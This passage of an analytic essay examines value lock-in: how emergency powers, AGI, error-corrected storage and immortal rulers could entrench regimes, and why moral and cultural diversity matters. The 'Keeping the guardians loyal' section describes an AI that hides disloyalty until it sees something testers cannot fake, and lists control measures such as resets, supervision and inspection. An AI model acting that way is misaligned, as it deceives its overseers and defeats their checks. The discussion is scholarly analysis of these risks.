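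The size of the effect evidently depends on how the researchers model it. The direction of causation is also uncertain, since a leader who already wants to weaken democracy has a reason to declare an emergency. The first edition compares emergencies to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse. Turkey fits both descriptions. Lührmann and Rooney note that the emergency its government declared after the failed coup of July 2016 was scheduled for three months and lasted two years. In that time the government dismissed more than 100,000 public employees and changed the constitution to strengthen the president.

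The pandemic offers a larger and more encouraging sample. According to International IDEA's *Pandemic states of emergency*, as many as 93 countries had a state of emergency in March 2020, but the average after 1 July was 51. Many governments therefore ended their emergencies, although some that did so in the summer declared another within months. The V-Dem Institute, a research centre in Gothenburg that measures democracy, found in December 2020 that governments' renewed measures seemed closer to democratic standards than those of the first wave.

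Counting emergency declarations can still miss how governments use extraordinary powers. The V-Dem Institute's *Pandemic Backsliding* reports that on 30 March 2020 Hungary's parliament let the prime minister, Viktor Orbán, rule by decree indefinitely. Parliament ended that arrangement in June, but the government declared a new emergency in November and another in 2022 because of the war in Ukraine. Each emergency had its own justification, but rule by decree returned each time. An Israel Democracy Institute study of South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey found that governments can also undermine democracy by using extraordinary powers that no law calls emergency powers, or merely by describing ordinary measures as urgent.

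Legal limits help only if officials obey them. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* examined 853 declarations and classed 115, about 13 per cent, as unlawful. Autocratic governments were more likely than democratic ones to break their own constitutions. In South Korea in December 2024, by contrast, the National Assembly voted down President Yoon Suk Yeol's declaration of martial law within hours. Soldiers had entered the building, but members could still meet and vote, and the army and police did not violently suppress them.

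### Why past orders ended

Finnveden and colleagues list four things that have brought down governments and argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could weaken or remove each one. AGI here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human.

Foreign pressure is the most obvious reason regimes end. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years before it lost a war, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies invaded. Foreign countries can also weaken a regime by example. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Finnveden and colleagues cite, argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people in freer countries were plainly richer and happier. A world government would have no foreign rivals to fight it or to show its people a better alternative. Such a government is possible without AGI,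 but AGI could help create one by giving a single country an overwhelming lead, or by letting rivals bind themselves to a common authority.

A leader's death can change a regime's ideology because successors have their own ideas. Caplan considers succession by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. An analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. This is compatible with Caplan's view, because most dictators lose power before old age, but an heir may still undo the life's work of those who avoid being overthrown. AI systems do not age, and a regime could keep copies of them in many places.

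New technology changes which values flourish. Farming brought people together in larger groups and probably made hierarchy more acceptable, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. This source of change would end at technological maturity, when people have invented every major technology. It might stop mattering earlier if one coalition were so far ahead that no invention would let its rivals catch up.

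Rebellion usually succeeds when soldiers, police or officials join it or stand aside. A regime with an automated army would not need their consent. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, extends the point to the whole population. Throughout history elites have needed people to work and fight for them, which gave elites a reason to accept public education and other reforms. If machines did the work and the fighting, that reason would disappear. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely but catastrophic outcome.

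Watching the population closely enough to prevent revolt would be expensive at first. Finnveden and colleagues note that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent computer chips with roughly the processing power of a human brain. Renting that much computing power around the clock to watch each of eight billion people would have cost $700 trillion a year, about seven times world output. The price of computation has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold each decade. A hundredfold fall would cut the cost to $7 trillion a year, and would take between eight and 26 years at those rates. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that a regime would need to watch everyone so closely, since it would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival power or escaping into space.

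Natural disasters would be a smaller threat. Finnveden and colleagues cite Ord's estimate that natural causes have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying humanity or its potential in a century. Even at that rate, the chance of avoiding such a disaster for a million years would be 37 per cent (0.9999^10,000). Asteroids and supervolcanoes are dangerous mainly because dust blocks the sun and crops fail, but AI systems don't need crops and could run on nuclear power.

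### Storing values without loss

Even after a regime had outlived its enemies, its leaders could lose track of its original values. A written constitution preserves words, but people argue about how they apply to cases the drafters never imagined. Finnveden and colleagues propose storing a mind instead, either a digital copy of a human brain or an AI that has spent a long time learning exactly what the regime's founders meant. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution, a job that now falls to the Supreme Court.

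Digital storage allows this information to last because copies can correct one another. If one copy of a file differs from the others, the computer follows the majority. Suppose that each copy has a 1 per cent chance of error, and that the errors are independent, so one copy's failure makes no other failure more likely. A majority of three goes wrong only if at least two copies do:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

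| Copies | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 per cent |
| 3 | 0.03 per cent |
| 5 | 0.001 per cent |
| 7 | 0.00003 per cent |

Each extra pair of copies makes errors roughly thirty times rarer, so keeping values intact for millions of years would take little additional hardware.

This calculation doesn't hold if the copies share errors. If a tenth of errors affect every copy at once, because of a fault in the software they all run, for example, then three copies fail about 0.12 per cent of the time. Five copies fail about 0.10 per cent of the time, which is a hundred times as often as if their errors were independent. Adding more copies can't bring the figure below 0.1 per cent. Finnveden and colleagues think that independence is a fair assumption for small hardware faults but not for larger disruptions, such as a meteor that hits a computer and destroys everything on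 it. Storing copies on different continents would protect against the meteor, but every copy would still reproduce a mistake in the original. If the coalition's curriculum contained a moral error like Huxley's enthusiasm for eugenics, error correction would preserve it.

### Keeping the guardians loyal

The AI systems that run such an institution would also have to keep its founders' values. People's values change when they go hungry, grow old, face social pressure or hear a new argument. Designers might be able to leave most of these causes out of an AI system. But an AI that governs has to keep learning about the world, and if its values are mixed up with its other knowledge, as people's seem to be, learning could change them. Error correction would not prevent this, because the computer would be working correctly when the values changed.

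Finnveden and colleagues suggest several precautions:

- For an important decision, the institution could start up fresh copies of the original AI, which have had no time to drift. It could present the evidence to each copy in a different order and then let the copies compare their conclusions.
- It could frequently reset AI systems that do routine work to a state that other systems have already tested.
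- Where a job requires long experience, copies with less experience could supervise and have the power to stop anything catastrophic.
- Supervisors could inspect an AI's internal workings for signs of disloyalty, if they can learn to interpret them.

These methods have weaknesses. A disloyal AI might behave well until it saw something its testers could not fake, such as the solution to a mathematical problem that is easy to check but practically impossible to solve. Copies of one AI also share their training and habits of thought, so an argument that misleads one may mislead them all. Varying the evidence makes their errors more independent, but nobody knows by how much.

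An institution that feared drift enough could avoid its causes. It could forbid its AI systems from considering certain arguments and, if it controlled the world, forbid everyone else too. Even an incoherent set of values might then last, because nobody would be allowed to discover the incoherence. At the extreme, the institution could halt all technological and social change so that no unfamiliar case ever arose. Finnveden and colleagues also point out that AI systems may themselves have moral standing, in which case constantly resetting and testing them could be a grave wrong, though this wouldn't stop an unscrupulous regime.

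### Rulers who never die and citizens made to agree

MacAskill describes other ways for values to persist, some of which need no AI guardian. If medicine could stop ageing, the people who hold power during the transition to AGI might keep it. He imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind to a computer and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Such a regime might never end unless outsiders intervened.

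Parents and governments might also become able to choose the values of the next generation, whether AI systems or biological children. MacAskill thinks the subjects of a permanent dictatorship would be more likely to support it sincerely, because someone had designed them to, than to hate it secretly. Such a dictatorship would need no secret police. The same ability could fix values in a democracy. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones replace them. If moral progress works the same way, parents who all chose to have children with respectable opinions could end it without intending to.

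Adults might alter themselves as well. A religious believer could choose to become permanently certain of their faith, whatever evidence appeared later. Extremists might do this first, but MacAskill expects everyone else to face social pressure to do the same, since refusing to make one's horror of racism or communism unshakeable might look suspect. Someone who adopts a preference to obey a certain teacher, and to keep that preference, is also unlikely ever to undo the change.

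A global concentration of power, or lasting defence-dominance, would help any of these arrangements survive. MacAskill adds that people who fight their way to sole rule are more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. He thinks settling space could make defence-dominance permanent if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack. How people first divided the stars would then matter for as long as civilisation lasted. A "finders keepers" rule would favour whoever was strongest at the time, while an auction would favour whoever was richest.

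Governments could also lock themselves into an agreement. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) suggest that two countries could build their automated armies to obey a treaty, each in a way that the other could verify. This would solve the problem that defeated the Baruch Plan in 1946, when neither side trusted the other to keep its word, but the treaty might remain in force even if both governments came to regret it.

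### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime does not need all of this technology at the start. Suppose the leaders of a new world government are fairly confident of staying in power for ten years. In that time they find ways to secure another twenty years, and they use those twenty to secure forty. MacAskill calls this process, in which a short hold on power becomes an indefinite one, "lock-in escape velocity." If the periods keep doubling, the regime reaches its ten-millionth year in about twenty stages.

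Whether it gets that far depends on how the risk of losing power changes from one stage to the next. The table shows a regime with a 10 per cent chance of falling in its first stage, under three assumptions about the risk in later stages.

| Stages completed | Years in power | Survival if the risk stays at 10 per cent | Survival if the risk is 10 per cent divided by the stage number | Survival if the risk halves each stage |
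|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90 per cent | 90 per cent | 90 per cent |
| 5 | 310 | 59 per cent | 79 per cent | 82 per cent |
| 10 | 10,230 | 35 per cent | 74 per cent | 81 per cent |
| 20 | 10.5 million | 12 per cent | 69 per cent | 81 per cent |
| Without end | – | 0 | 0 | 81 per cent |

With a constant risk of 10 per cent per stage, the chance of surviving twenty stages is 0.9^20, or 12 per cent, and it keeps falling towards zero. If the risk starts at 10 per cent and halves at each stage, the chance of survival is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 and so on, which levels off at about 81 per cent. But a falling risk is not enough by itself. In the middle case, the risk is 10 per cent divided by the stage number, which gives 10, 5, 3.3 and 2.5 per cent for the first four stages. These risks add up without limit, so the regime eventually falls. A regime has a chance of lasting for ever only if the risks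 of all future stages add up to a finite total.

Even a constant risk of 10 per cent per stage is alarming. Because each stage is twice as long as the last, the risk per year halves from one stage to the next. Such a regime is certain to fall eventually, but it has about a one in eight chance of lasting ten million years, which is long enough to count as lock-in.

If each stage carried an extra 1 per cent risk that the rulers could never learn to prevent, the survival rate after twenty stages in the most favourable case would be about 66 per cent instead of 81, and it would keep falling towards zero. Believers in escape velocity therefore have to assume that rulers can keep reducing nearly every kind of risk, including those nobody has thought of yet.

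MacAskill suggests that escape velocity may be possible before AGI exists. For example, the American founders wrote liberal values into a constitution that has lasted for more than two centuries. If the United States led the development of superintelligence and built those values into AI-run institutions, the founders would have influenced the far future without foreseeing how.

### How an emergency measure could escape

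The pathogen kit could make a temporary convergence permanent because the danger never clearly ends. Governments could lift pandemic restrictions when hospitals emptied, and voters could see this for themselves. But a year without an attack might mean either that the danger has passed or that the inspections are working. The inspectors would hold most of the evidence, and they would have their own reasons to prefer the explanation that inspections are working.

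Suppose the coalition gives its inspectorate five years. Officials use that time to build a surveillance network that catches people trying to make the pathogen. At the first renewal, they can cite those arrests, and they can also see which politicians are organising against them. By the second renewal, teachers who trained under the common curriculum run most of the schools. A permanent regime could emerge this way without anyone planning it. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that better surveillance could both stop bioterrorists and help authoritarian governments find dissenters, so the measures that reduce the danger may also entrench the people in charge.

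Rapid change would add to the pressure. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI could speed up inventions, shifts of power and wars so much that leaders would have to make society far more stable just to stay in power, or stay alive, for a normal lifespan. Once they had set up central enforcement and constant checks on important AI systems, extending the arrangement from decades to centuries might take little extra effort.

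MacAskill mentions that the world could begin by committing only to some minimal moral norms, which might then lead to a more thorough lock-in. He does not spell out the steps, but a ban on making the pathogen could start the process. An official body would have to decide which experiments come too close to making it. It might then forbid people to publish certain results, to teach certain techniques and finally to argue that the ban is too strict, on the grounds that campaigning for repeal weakens humanity's protection. Each extension would follow from the one before, although few of the original signatories would have agreed to the last.

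This is possible, but it is not a general tendency. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 for an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. That made a temporary measure permanent, but it remained a treaty about nuclear weapons, and members kept the right to leave. Its inspectors depended on governments that disagreed about most other things and did not want the inspectors' powers to grow. A minimal norm is more likely to expand when the body that interprets it also controls enforcement and answers to no one outside.

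### Doubts about lock-in

Hanson disputes most of this in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. He argues that immortality does not make values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive their members indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. Software is immortal too, but people keep altering it, and old programs stop working. Nor does immortality lead to conquest, he argues, since many immortal beings could compete without any of them winning.

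Hanson's examples show that long life alone doesn't produce lock-in, but they are weaker evidence against an institution designed to prevent change. Firms change largely because new people join them and competitors force them to adapt. An old program usually fails because the machines around it have changed while it has stayed the same, which suggests that stored values might become hard to apply, not that they would change. Hanson also doubts that an AI's values would sit in a separate part of its mind, safe from whatever else it learned. Finnveden and colleagues share that doubt, which is why they rely on resets, supervision and votes among copies.

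Hanson's objection about who would take over the world is stronger. He thinks MacAskill's argument needs a single AI to improve so suddenly that it overpowers everyone else, which he considers unlikely. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply in effect that gradual growth could still produce a winner. In their toy example, an economy's size at time *t* is e^(*t*²), so its growth keeps accelerating. A country one unit of time ahead of its rival is about 20 times as large at *t* = 1 and 150 times as large at *t* = 2. But the formula assumes that the rival can never buy, copy or steal the leader's technology. Rivals who saw the gap opening might also go to war before it grew too wide.

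MacAskill wants some institutions to be strong enough to stop any one set of values from winning by force before people have had time to reflect. He admits that this is a paradox, since it means locking in a few things to prevent a worse lock-in. Hanson's most awkward point for MacAskill is his reply that a central power able to limit competition between cultures is the most likely cause of premature convergence. The same objection applies to the coalition, which also proposes a strong authority as protection against a greater danger.

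Karnofsky believes lock-in is a real possibility, but he lists it among the weakest parts of his case that this may be the most important century in history, and calls his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". He thinks new technology could plausibly end ageing, administrative chaos and shortages, but would not obviously stop societies from attacking one another. Competition might cease if one power gained a huge lead, if the major powers divided up the galaxy by treaty, or if settlements in space were easy to defend. Even if it continued for ever, the future could still be predictable, because the most productive and aggressive beings would tend to crowd out the rest, regardless of what anyone had wanted.

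He also gives a reason to expect eventual lock-in. An open society can always close later, and once closed it may never reopen. If its chance of closing permanently were 0.1 per cent each year, it would have a 63 per cent chance of closing within a thousand years and a 99 per cent chance within five thousand. The conclusion depends on the yearly risk staying the same. An open society could work to reduce that risk, just as a closed one works to reduce the risk of revolt, and if the risk fell fast enough, the society might stay open indefinitely.

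The largest technical gap is alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that their makers intend. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that there was no widely agreed solution. Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in requires solving only an easier version of the problem, because human-level AI would be enough, a dominant institution without competitors could use slow and costly methods, and the AI's values would only have to be close to the founders'. They also expect that if people deploy AGI widely without solving alignment, misaligned AI systems will probably end up ruling the world. Their argument supports the claim that something could become permanent, but doesn't assure the coalition that it would be the ethic it had chosen.

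Lock-in might also take less deliberate effort than these schemes suggest. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how values could become fixed in the objectives of AI systems that allocate resources, and remain there after people's moral understanding has changed. By then, human institutions may have lost the skills to take back control. The paper is speculative, but the inertia it describes resembles that of old computer systems that banks and ministries are afraid to replace.

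Finnveden and colleagues regard the arguments about storing information and preventing disruption as solid. They are somewhat less certain about those on aligning AI and stopping drift, because they cannot show that they have found every source of drift. They are especially confident that a civilisation on Earth could stay stable for millions of years, since it could do so by stagnating completely. Leaving aside interference from aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could last a trillion years, and they put at least a 20 per cent probability on its being feasible. These judgements are about what is possible and are a much weaker guide to what people will do.

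MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the long-run future could be, mostly through causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. He bases this partly on the forecasting site Metaculus, which gave a 77 per cent chance of AGI by 2045 when he wrote his essay, and partly on how often rulers throughout history have tried to entrench themselves. That history is good evidence that some people would attempt lock-in if they could, but there is no comparable record of how often such attempts would succeed with AGI, so the figure of a third is his personal judgement.

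## What is lost when moral diversity goes?

If the coalition's common ethic became permanent, no one with a different ethic would be left to point out its mistakes. How much that matters depends on how often people with different ethics correct one another. A uniform world might also lose ways of life that are worth having even if they teach outsiders nothing.

### Dissent and experiments in living

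John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), gave the classic defence of dissent. He argued against silencing any opinion, however few people hold it, for four reasons:

- The opinion may be true, and anyone who suppresses it assumes that they cannot be wrong.
- Even if it is mostly false, it may contain a part of the truth that the prevailing opinion leaves out.
- If the prevailing opinion is wholly true, people who never hear it challenged will hold it as a prejudice, without understanding the grounds for it.
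- They may eventually forget what it means, and repeat it without letting it affect how they live.

Mill argues that people may act on an opinion if everyone has had the chance to refute it and nobody has managed to. A government that forbids the attempt loses its grounds for confidence in the opinion. He is answering an objection he raises himself, that governments should be free to ban a doctrine they sincerely believe to be dangerous, just as they may still tax and fight after levying bad taxes and fighting unjust wars. On this view, the coalition may ban the pathogen kit on its best judgement, but it may not stop people from arguing that the ban is a mistake.

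The coalition could answer that its ethic doesn't have to be true, because people need to believe it to survive. Mill met similar claims about beliefs that Victorian society supposedly needed, and he replied that a belief's usefulness is as open to dispute as its truth. This is a strong reply to the coalition, since a common ethic would probably add little protection against a weapon that a few people could use, and officials who banned debate about the ethic's usefulness might never find that out.

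Mill thought that some speech could be restricted. In his example, a newspaper may print the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but the police may punish a man who shouts it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. By the same reasoning, a government could stop people from publishing instructions for making the pathogen. The case would be harder if a scientist published a paper that argued the pathogen was less deadly than the inspectors claimed, and that included data that would help someone make it. The paper would be both a legitimate criticism and a danger, and Mill's distinction doesn't settle which should count for more.

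Mill also wanted "different experiments of living", in which people test ways of life by trying them. He credited Europe's progress to the variety of its nations and classes, and contrasted it with China, which he believed had made its people alike and then stopped progressing for thousands of years. The comparison is poor evidence because China changed a great deal over that time and probably led the world in technology in the eleventh century. Europe and China also differed in many ways besides variety.

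A more serious difficulty is that people seldom choose the experiments they take part in. Mill required those who experiment to do so at their own risk. A commune of adults who can leave meets this condition, but a society that keeps girls out of school is experimenting on people who never agreed to it. His argument therefore justifies protecting a way of life only so far as its members are free to reject it.

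### Wrongs that nobody sees

Dissent is most useful if there is something important left to discover, and Evan Williams (2015) argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* that there almost certainly is. He defines a moral catastrophe as serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many members of a society share responsibility, and he thinks his own society, the United States, is probably committing one without knowing it.

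His first argument is historical. Nearly every past society oppressed people, fought needless wars or practised torture, and many of those responsible were sincerely proud of their conduct. The Romans thought themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, but they still crucified people and owned slaves. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the present generation were the first without such blind spots.

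He then shows how small doubts add up. Suppose that someone is 95 per cent confident that American imprisonment rates are not a moral catastrophe, and equally confident about the neglect of the world's poor and 13 other practices. If the 15 judgements are independent, the chance that all of them are right is:

0.95^15 ≈ 0.46

The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore 54 per cent. Williams considers this conservative, partly because some mistakes exclude one another. For example, a country cannot punish the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently. If all 15 mistakes excluded one another, the figure would rise to 75 per cent. But it would fall if mistakes tended to occur together, as they might if they all came from one faulty way of reasoning. If a society made either all the mistakes or none, it would be only 5 per cent. The starting figure of 5 per cent for each practice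 is invented, and with 1 per cent instead, the independent calculation gives 14 per cent. The historical argument is more convincing because it doesn't depend on such numbers.

People cannot deal with this problem just by being cautious. Fighting fewer wars might mean abandoning victims of tyranny, money spent guarding against one possible wrong cannot be spent guarding against another, and nobody can guard against a wrong that no one has thought of. Williams recommends learning faster and keeping society flexible enough to act on what it learns.

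Williams's example of what to avoid resembles the coalition's plan. In 1861, as southern states were leaving the Union, Congress passed the Corwin Amendment. It would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and prevented later amendments from changing this. Too few states ratified it. The amendment might have averted a civil war that killed more than 600,000 soldiers, but Williams thinks even that would not have justified it. He argues that even supporters of slavery should have rejected it, because they might have been wrong. He prefers laws with sunset clauses, which lapse unless people who have lived under them choose to renew them.

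Flexibility has its own dangers. In *Are we in the midst of an ongoing moral catastrophe?* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher points out that moral revolutionaries have often seized power and led their societies to disaster, and that constitutions entrench some values partly to prevent this. Open debate could also spread errors if people are biased towards them. But it matters what a constitution entrenches. A protected right to criticise the government helps people discover mistakes in other laws, whereas the Corwin Amendment would have stopped them from correcting a mistake they had already discovered.

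Williams's argument supports diversity only indirectly, because he wants good ideas to spread through the whole population, which is a kind of convergence. Several moral traditions are useful if they have different blind spots. Suppose each of ten traditions has an 80 per cent chance of overlooking some wrong. If their blind spots are independent, all ten will overlook it only 11 per cent of the time (0.8^10), while a single worldwide tradition would overlook it 80 per cent of the time. If all ten share the same blind spot, they do no better than one. Even when one tradition recognises the wrong, its members must still persuade people in the others, and they may fail.

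### The value of keeping a choice open

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open when one may learn something before making it. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out a version of it in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how valuable it will be if left wild. If people preserve the area now, they can still develop it later, but they cannot undo development.

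The area's future value is P if people preserve it and D if they develop it. Someone who must decide now can only choose the alternative with the higher average value, and so gets max(E[P], E[D]), where E means the average over all the possibilities. Someone who preserves the area until they learn P and D can choose the better one in every case, and so gets E[max(P, D)] on average. The second amount is never smaller, and it is larger whenever the information might change the decision. The difference is the option value, which Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value. An analyst who compares only the averages will therefore approve too much irreversible development, even if nobody minds taking risks.

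The same reasoning applies to values. Suppose that the coalition has 60 per cent credence in value system A and 40 per cent in system B. Count the outcome as 1 if humanity finally settles on the right system and 0 if it settles on the wrong one. Settling on A now is worth 0.6. If the coalition keeps both systems alive instead, suppose it has a 50 per cent chance of learning which is right. If it learns, it chooses correctly and scores 1. If not, it settles on A and can expect 0.6 as before:

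0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8

Keeping the choice open is therefore worth an extra 0.2. If the coalition has no chance of learning anything, it is worth nothing.

Real evidence about values would rarely be conclusive. Suppose instead that evidence is certain to arrive, but points to the right system only some of the time:

| How often the evidence points to the right system | Value of waiting | Option value |
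|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent | 0.6 | 0 |
| 70 per cent | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 80 per cent | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 90 per cent | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 100 per cent | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Evidence that is right 60 per cent of the time is better than chance, but it is worthless here because, even if it favoured B, it would raise the coalition's credence in B only to 50 per cent, which is not enough to justify a change.

People must also be willing to act on what they learn. If there were only an even chance that officials would give up A after learning that B was right, the option value in the original example would fall from 0.2 to 0.1. The example also assumes that waiting does no harm, which would be false if the delay left everyone exposed to the pathogen. And it assumes there is an answer to discover. If people reflecting in good faith would never agree on one, waiting would need a different justification.

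Preserving B takes more than storing its books. Mill warned that people who no longer see diversity "speedily become unable to conceive" it. Confucian learning recovered from the Qin's suppression partly because scholars still remembered the texts. After two centuries of a single curriculum, B might appeal to no one, even if historians still knew what its followers had believed.

Moral diversity preserves option value only if people can switch from one view to another. If the followers of moral views A and B each controlled territory that no one could conquer, they might ignore all later evidence.

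### When groups agree too soon

The philosopher Kevin Zollman has studied whether a community can learn too little because its members share too much. He adapted a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), simulated scientists choose between an established method, whose success rate they know, and a new one that may be better or worse. In each round:

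- every scientist uses the method that currently looks better and records the results;
- scientists see the results of the others to whom a network connects them;
- they all revise their beliefs by the rules of probability.

Nobody tries the new method out of curiosity. If a run of bad luck makes it look worse to everyone, they all abandon it and get no further evidence that could correct them. Zollman found that communities in which everyone saw all the results agreed quickly, but those in which each scientist saw the results of only two neighbours settled on the better method more often, though they took longer.

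In a simplified example, three hospitals each try a new treatment on ten patients. Its true cure rate is 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for the old one, and doctors will drop it if it cures fewer than half the patients in their results. If the hospitals pool their 30 results, there is about a 10 per cent chance that they all drop the better treatment. If each hospital judges by its own patients, each has a 17 per cent chance of dropping it, but there is only a 0.5 per cent chance that all three do. At least one hospital will almost always continue, and its later results can correct the others. The drawback of judging separately is that 42 per cent of the time at least one hospital will return to the worse treatment until it hears from the rest.

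*The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2010) uses the example of stomach ulcers. After a 1954 study of more than a thousand patients found no bacteria in their stomachs, most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and later won a Nobel Prize. Zollman also found that stubborn scientists can keep an unpopular idea alive even if everyone shares results. But a community that was both stubborn and poorly connected did badly because its members disagreed for too long, so he recommends diversity that is temporary.

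Later work showed that the effect is fragile. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor, 2017) varied the model's settings and found that limited communication helps only when the problem is hard, meaning that the methods differ little, each test is small and there are few scientists. In the hospital example, with 100 patients at each hospital, the chance that pooled results would mislead them falls from 10 per cent to about 0.02 per cent, so the hospitals would gain almost nothing from not sharing results. *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction* (Daniel Frey and Dunja Šešelja, 2020) changed how the simulated scientists interact and choose theories, and found that the effect of closer connections depended heavily on such assumptions.

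Moral inquiry is hard in much the way the model requires. There are only about 200 countries, and a change in schooling or family law can take a generation to show its effects, while many other things change too. But the model also assumes that everyone can recognise success. Doctors with rival theories of ulcers agree on whether a patient has recovered, whereas one society may regard an obedient child as a success and another may prefer an independent one, and sharing results won't settle that dispute. The comparison with science works better for consequences that nearly everyone cares about, such as infant deaths, hunger and violence. The coalition would probably learn more about these by letting several countries use different curricula and comparing the results than by giving them all the same one.

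### Selection between cultures

Hanson thinks humanity once corrected harmful norms without anyone having to understand them. In *Our Big Oops*, he argues that cultures with harmful norms died out and their neighbours replaced them. Three hundred years ago, most people lived in one of hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures. He estimates in the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift* that each had about a thousand members. These cultures changed slowly, and any that adopted a damaging custom soon suffered for it through war, famine and disease.

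Nation-building then merged these cultures into a few hundred, Hanson argues, and the world's elites have since come to share one culture. Wealth and peace now let failing cultures survive, while the economy doubles in less than twenty years and activists change norms for reasons that have little to do with survival. He calls the result cultural drift. It affects norms that a whole society enforces. Hanson's example is the ban on selling organs, which every country except Iran has. If the ban is a mistake, other countries have only Iran's experience to learn that from. Machines are not affected in the same way, because a firm can adopt a new one without its rivals' permission, and competition still weeds out bad ones.

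The number of cultures matters to him because the more there are, the more likely it is that at least one can cope when conditions change. Suppose each culture has an independent 1 per cent chance of already having norms that suit the new conditions. Among 200,000 cultures, about 2,000 would be ready. Among 200, there would be two on average, but a 13 per cent chance of none. A single world culture would have a 99 per cent chance of being unprepared. Research by Galor, Klemp and Wainstock (2026), in *Cultural Evolution*, lends some support to a link between diversity and adaptation. Their theory connects differences in the diversity of ancestral populations with differences in their capacity to adapt, and they report consistent evidence from folklore, music and attitudes. But the research concerns how cultures became different, and does not test whether a global elite is now drifting towards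 harmful norms.

The main weakness of Hanson's argument is that surviving norms need not be good ones. Selection between cultures favours whatever makes a group numerous or strong. A people that enslaved its captives, married off its daughters at thirteen and sent every man to war might easily have displaced gentler neighbours. Slavery lasted for thousands of years under the strong selection that Hanson describes. He replies to such doubts that a lineage has to survive to achieve anything else. That is true, but it does not show that the societies that survive are good.

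Hanson's critics also ask why he sees a problem. He expects that if present trends continue, world population will fall and fast-growing religious groups such as the Amish will eventually take over. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a forum post, objects that this would be cultural selection working as it should. A reply in the same discussion, apparently by Hanson, concedes that people fear the change because they value their present culture, but adds that the fall of a culture this widespread would probably be destructive everywhere. The second point is stronger, because if a global culture fails, there is no healthy neighbouring culture to take its place.

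The prediction about the Amish is less persuasive. Hanson puts their doubling time at twenty years. At that rate, the present population of some 400,000 would multiply by about 33,000 over three centuries, reaching 13 billion. One commenter on the post expects that a much larger Amish population would change, with liberal groups breaking away. It is also uncertain whether a single elite culture exists, although surveys that show countries' average values moving apart are weak evidence about elites.

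Hanson admits that his remedies would have serious drawbacks. They include splitting the world into many insular groups, or reviving poverty, war and disease. Insular groups would also be hard to inspect for pathogen kits. Migration is a gentler way to test societies because people can leave a bad one without dying in it, but it works only while societies differ. Around three million people moved from East Germany to the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, which gave the world a good deal of evidence about the two systems.

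### Do cultures matter in themselves?

People may regret the loss of a culture even if it had nothing to teach them. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that many real goods conflict, so no single life or society can contain them all. A monastery and a trading city each make possible virtues that the other discourages, so a world with both contains more of value than a world with only one kind. Mill adds that different lives suit different people. A man cannot find boots that fit unless they are made to his measure or he has a whole warehouse to choose from, and Mill thought a suitable life was at least as hard to find.

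Other philosophers defend particular cultures because of what those cultures do for their members. Will Kymlicka argued in *Liberalism, Community and Culture* (1989) that people choose among options that their culture makes meaningful, so its collapse leaves them less able to choose. Charles Taylor, in *The Politics of Recognition* (1992), went further and defended Quebec's efforts to ensure that a French-speaking community would still exist in future generations.

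In *Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative* (1992), Jeremy Waldron rejected the idea that people need a culture of their own. He agreed that they need meaningful options, but saw no reason these should all come from one source. Someone in San Francisco may eat Chinese food, listen to Verdi and practise Buddhist meditation without living a confused or empty life. Waldron also thought that people who try to preserve a culture often freeze one version of something that had always been changing.

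Kwame Anthony Appiah takes a similar view in *Cosmopolitanism* (2006). He argues that cultures matter because they matter to people, and that if young villagers want to leave or live differently, it would be indecent to trap them to preserve the old ways. He also expects cultural mixing to produce new differences as old ones fade.

Waldron and Appiah argue convincingly against forced preservation. But their premise that people's own choices matter more than a culture's survival doesn't support the coalition, because it gives a government no more right to abolish a culture by force than to preserve one by force. Their argument is less convincing for losses that result from free choices. Each family in a small language community may sensibly raise its children in a world language that offers better jobs, even if every family would have preferred the old language to survive. Bilingual schools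 and subsidies can help without forcing anyone to stay.

### Slavery and abolition

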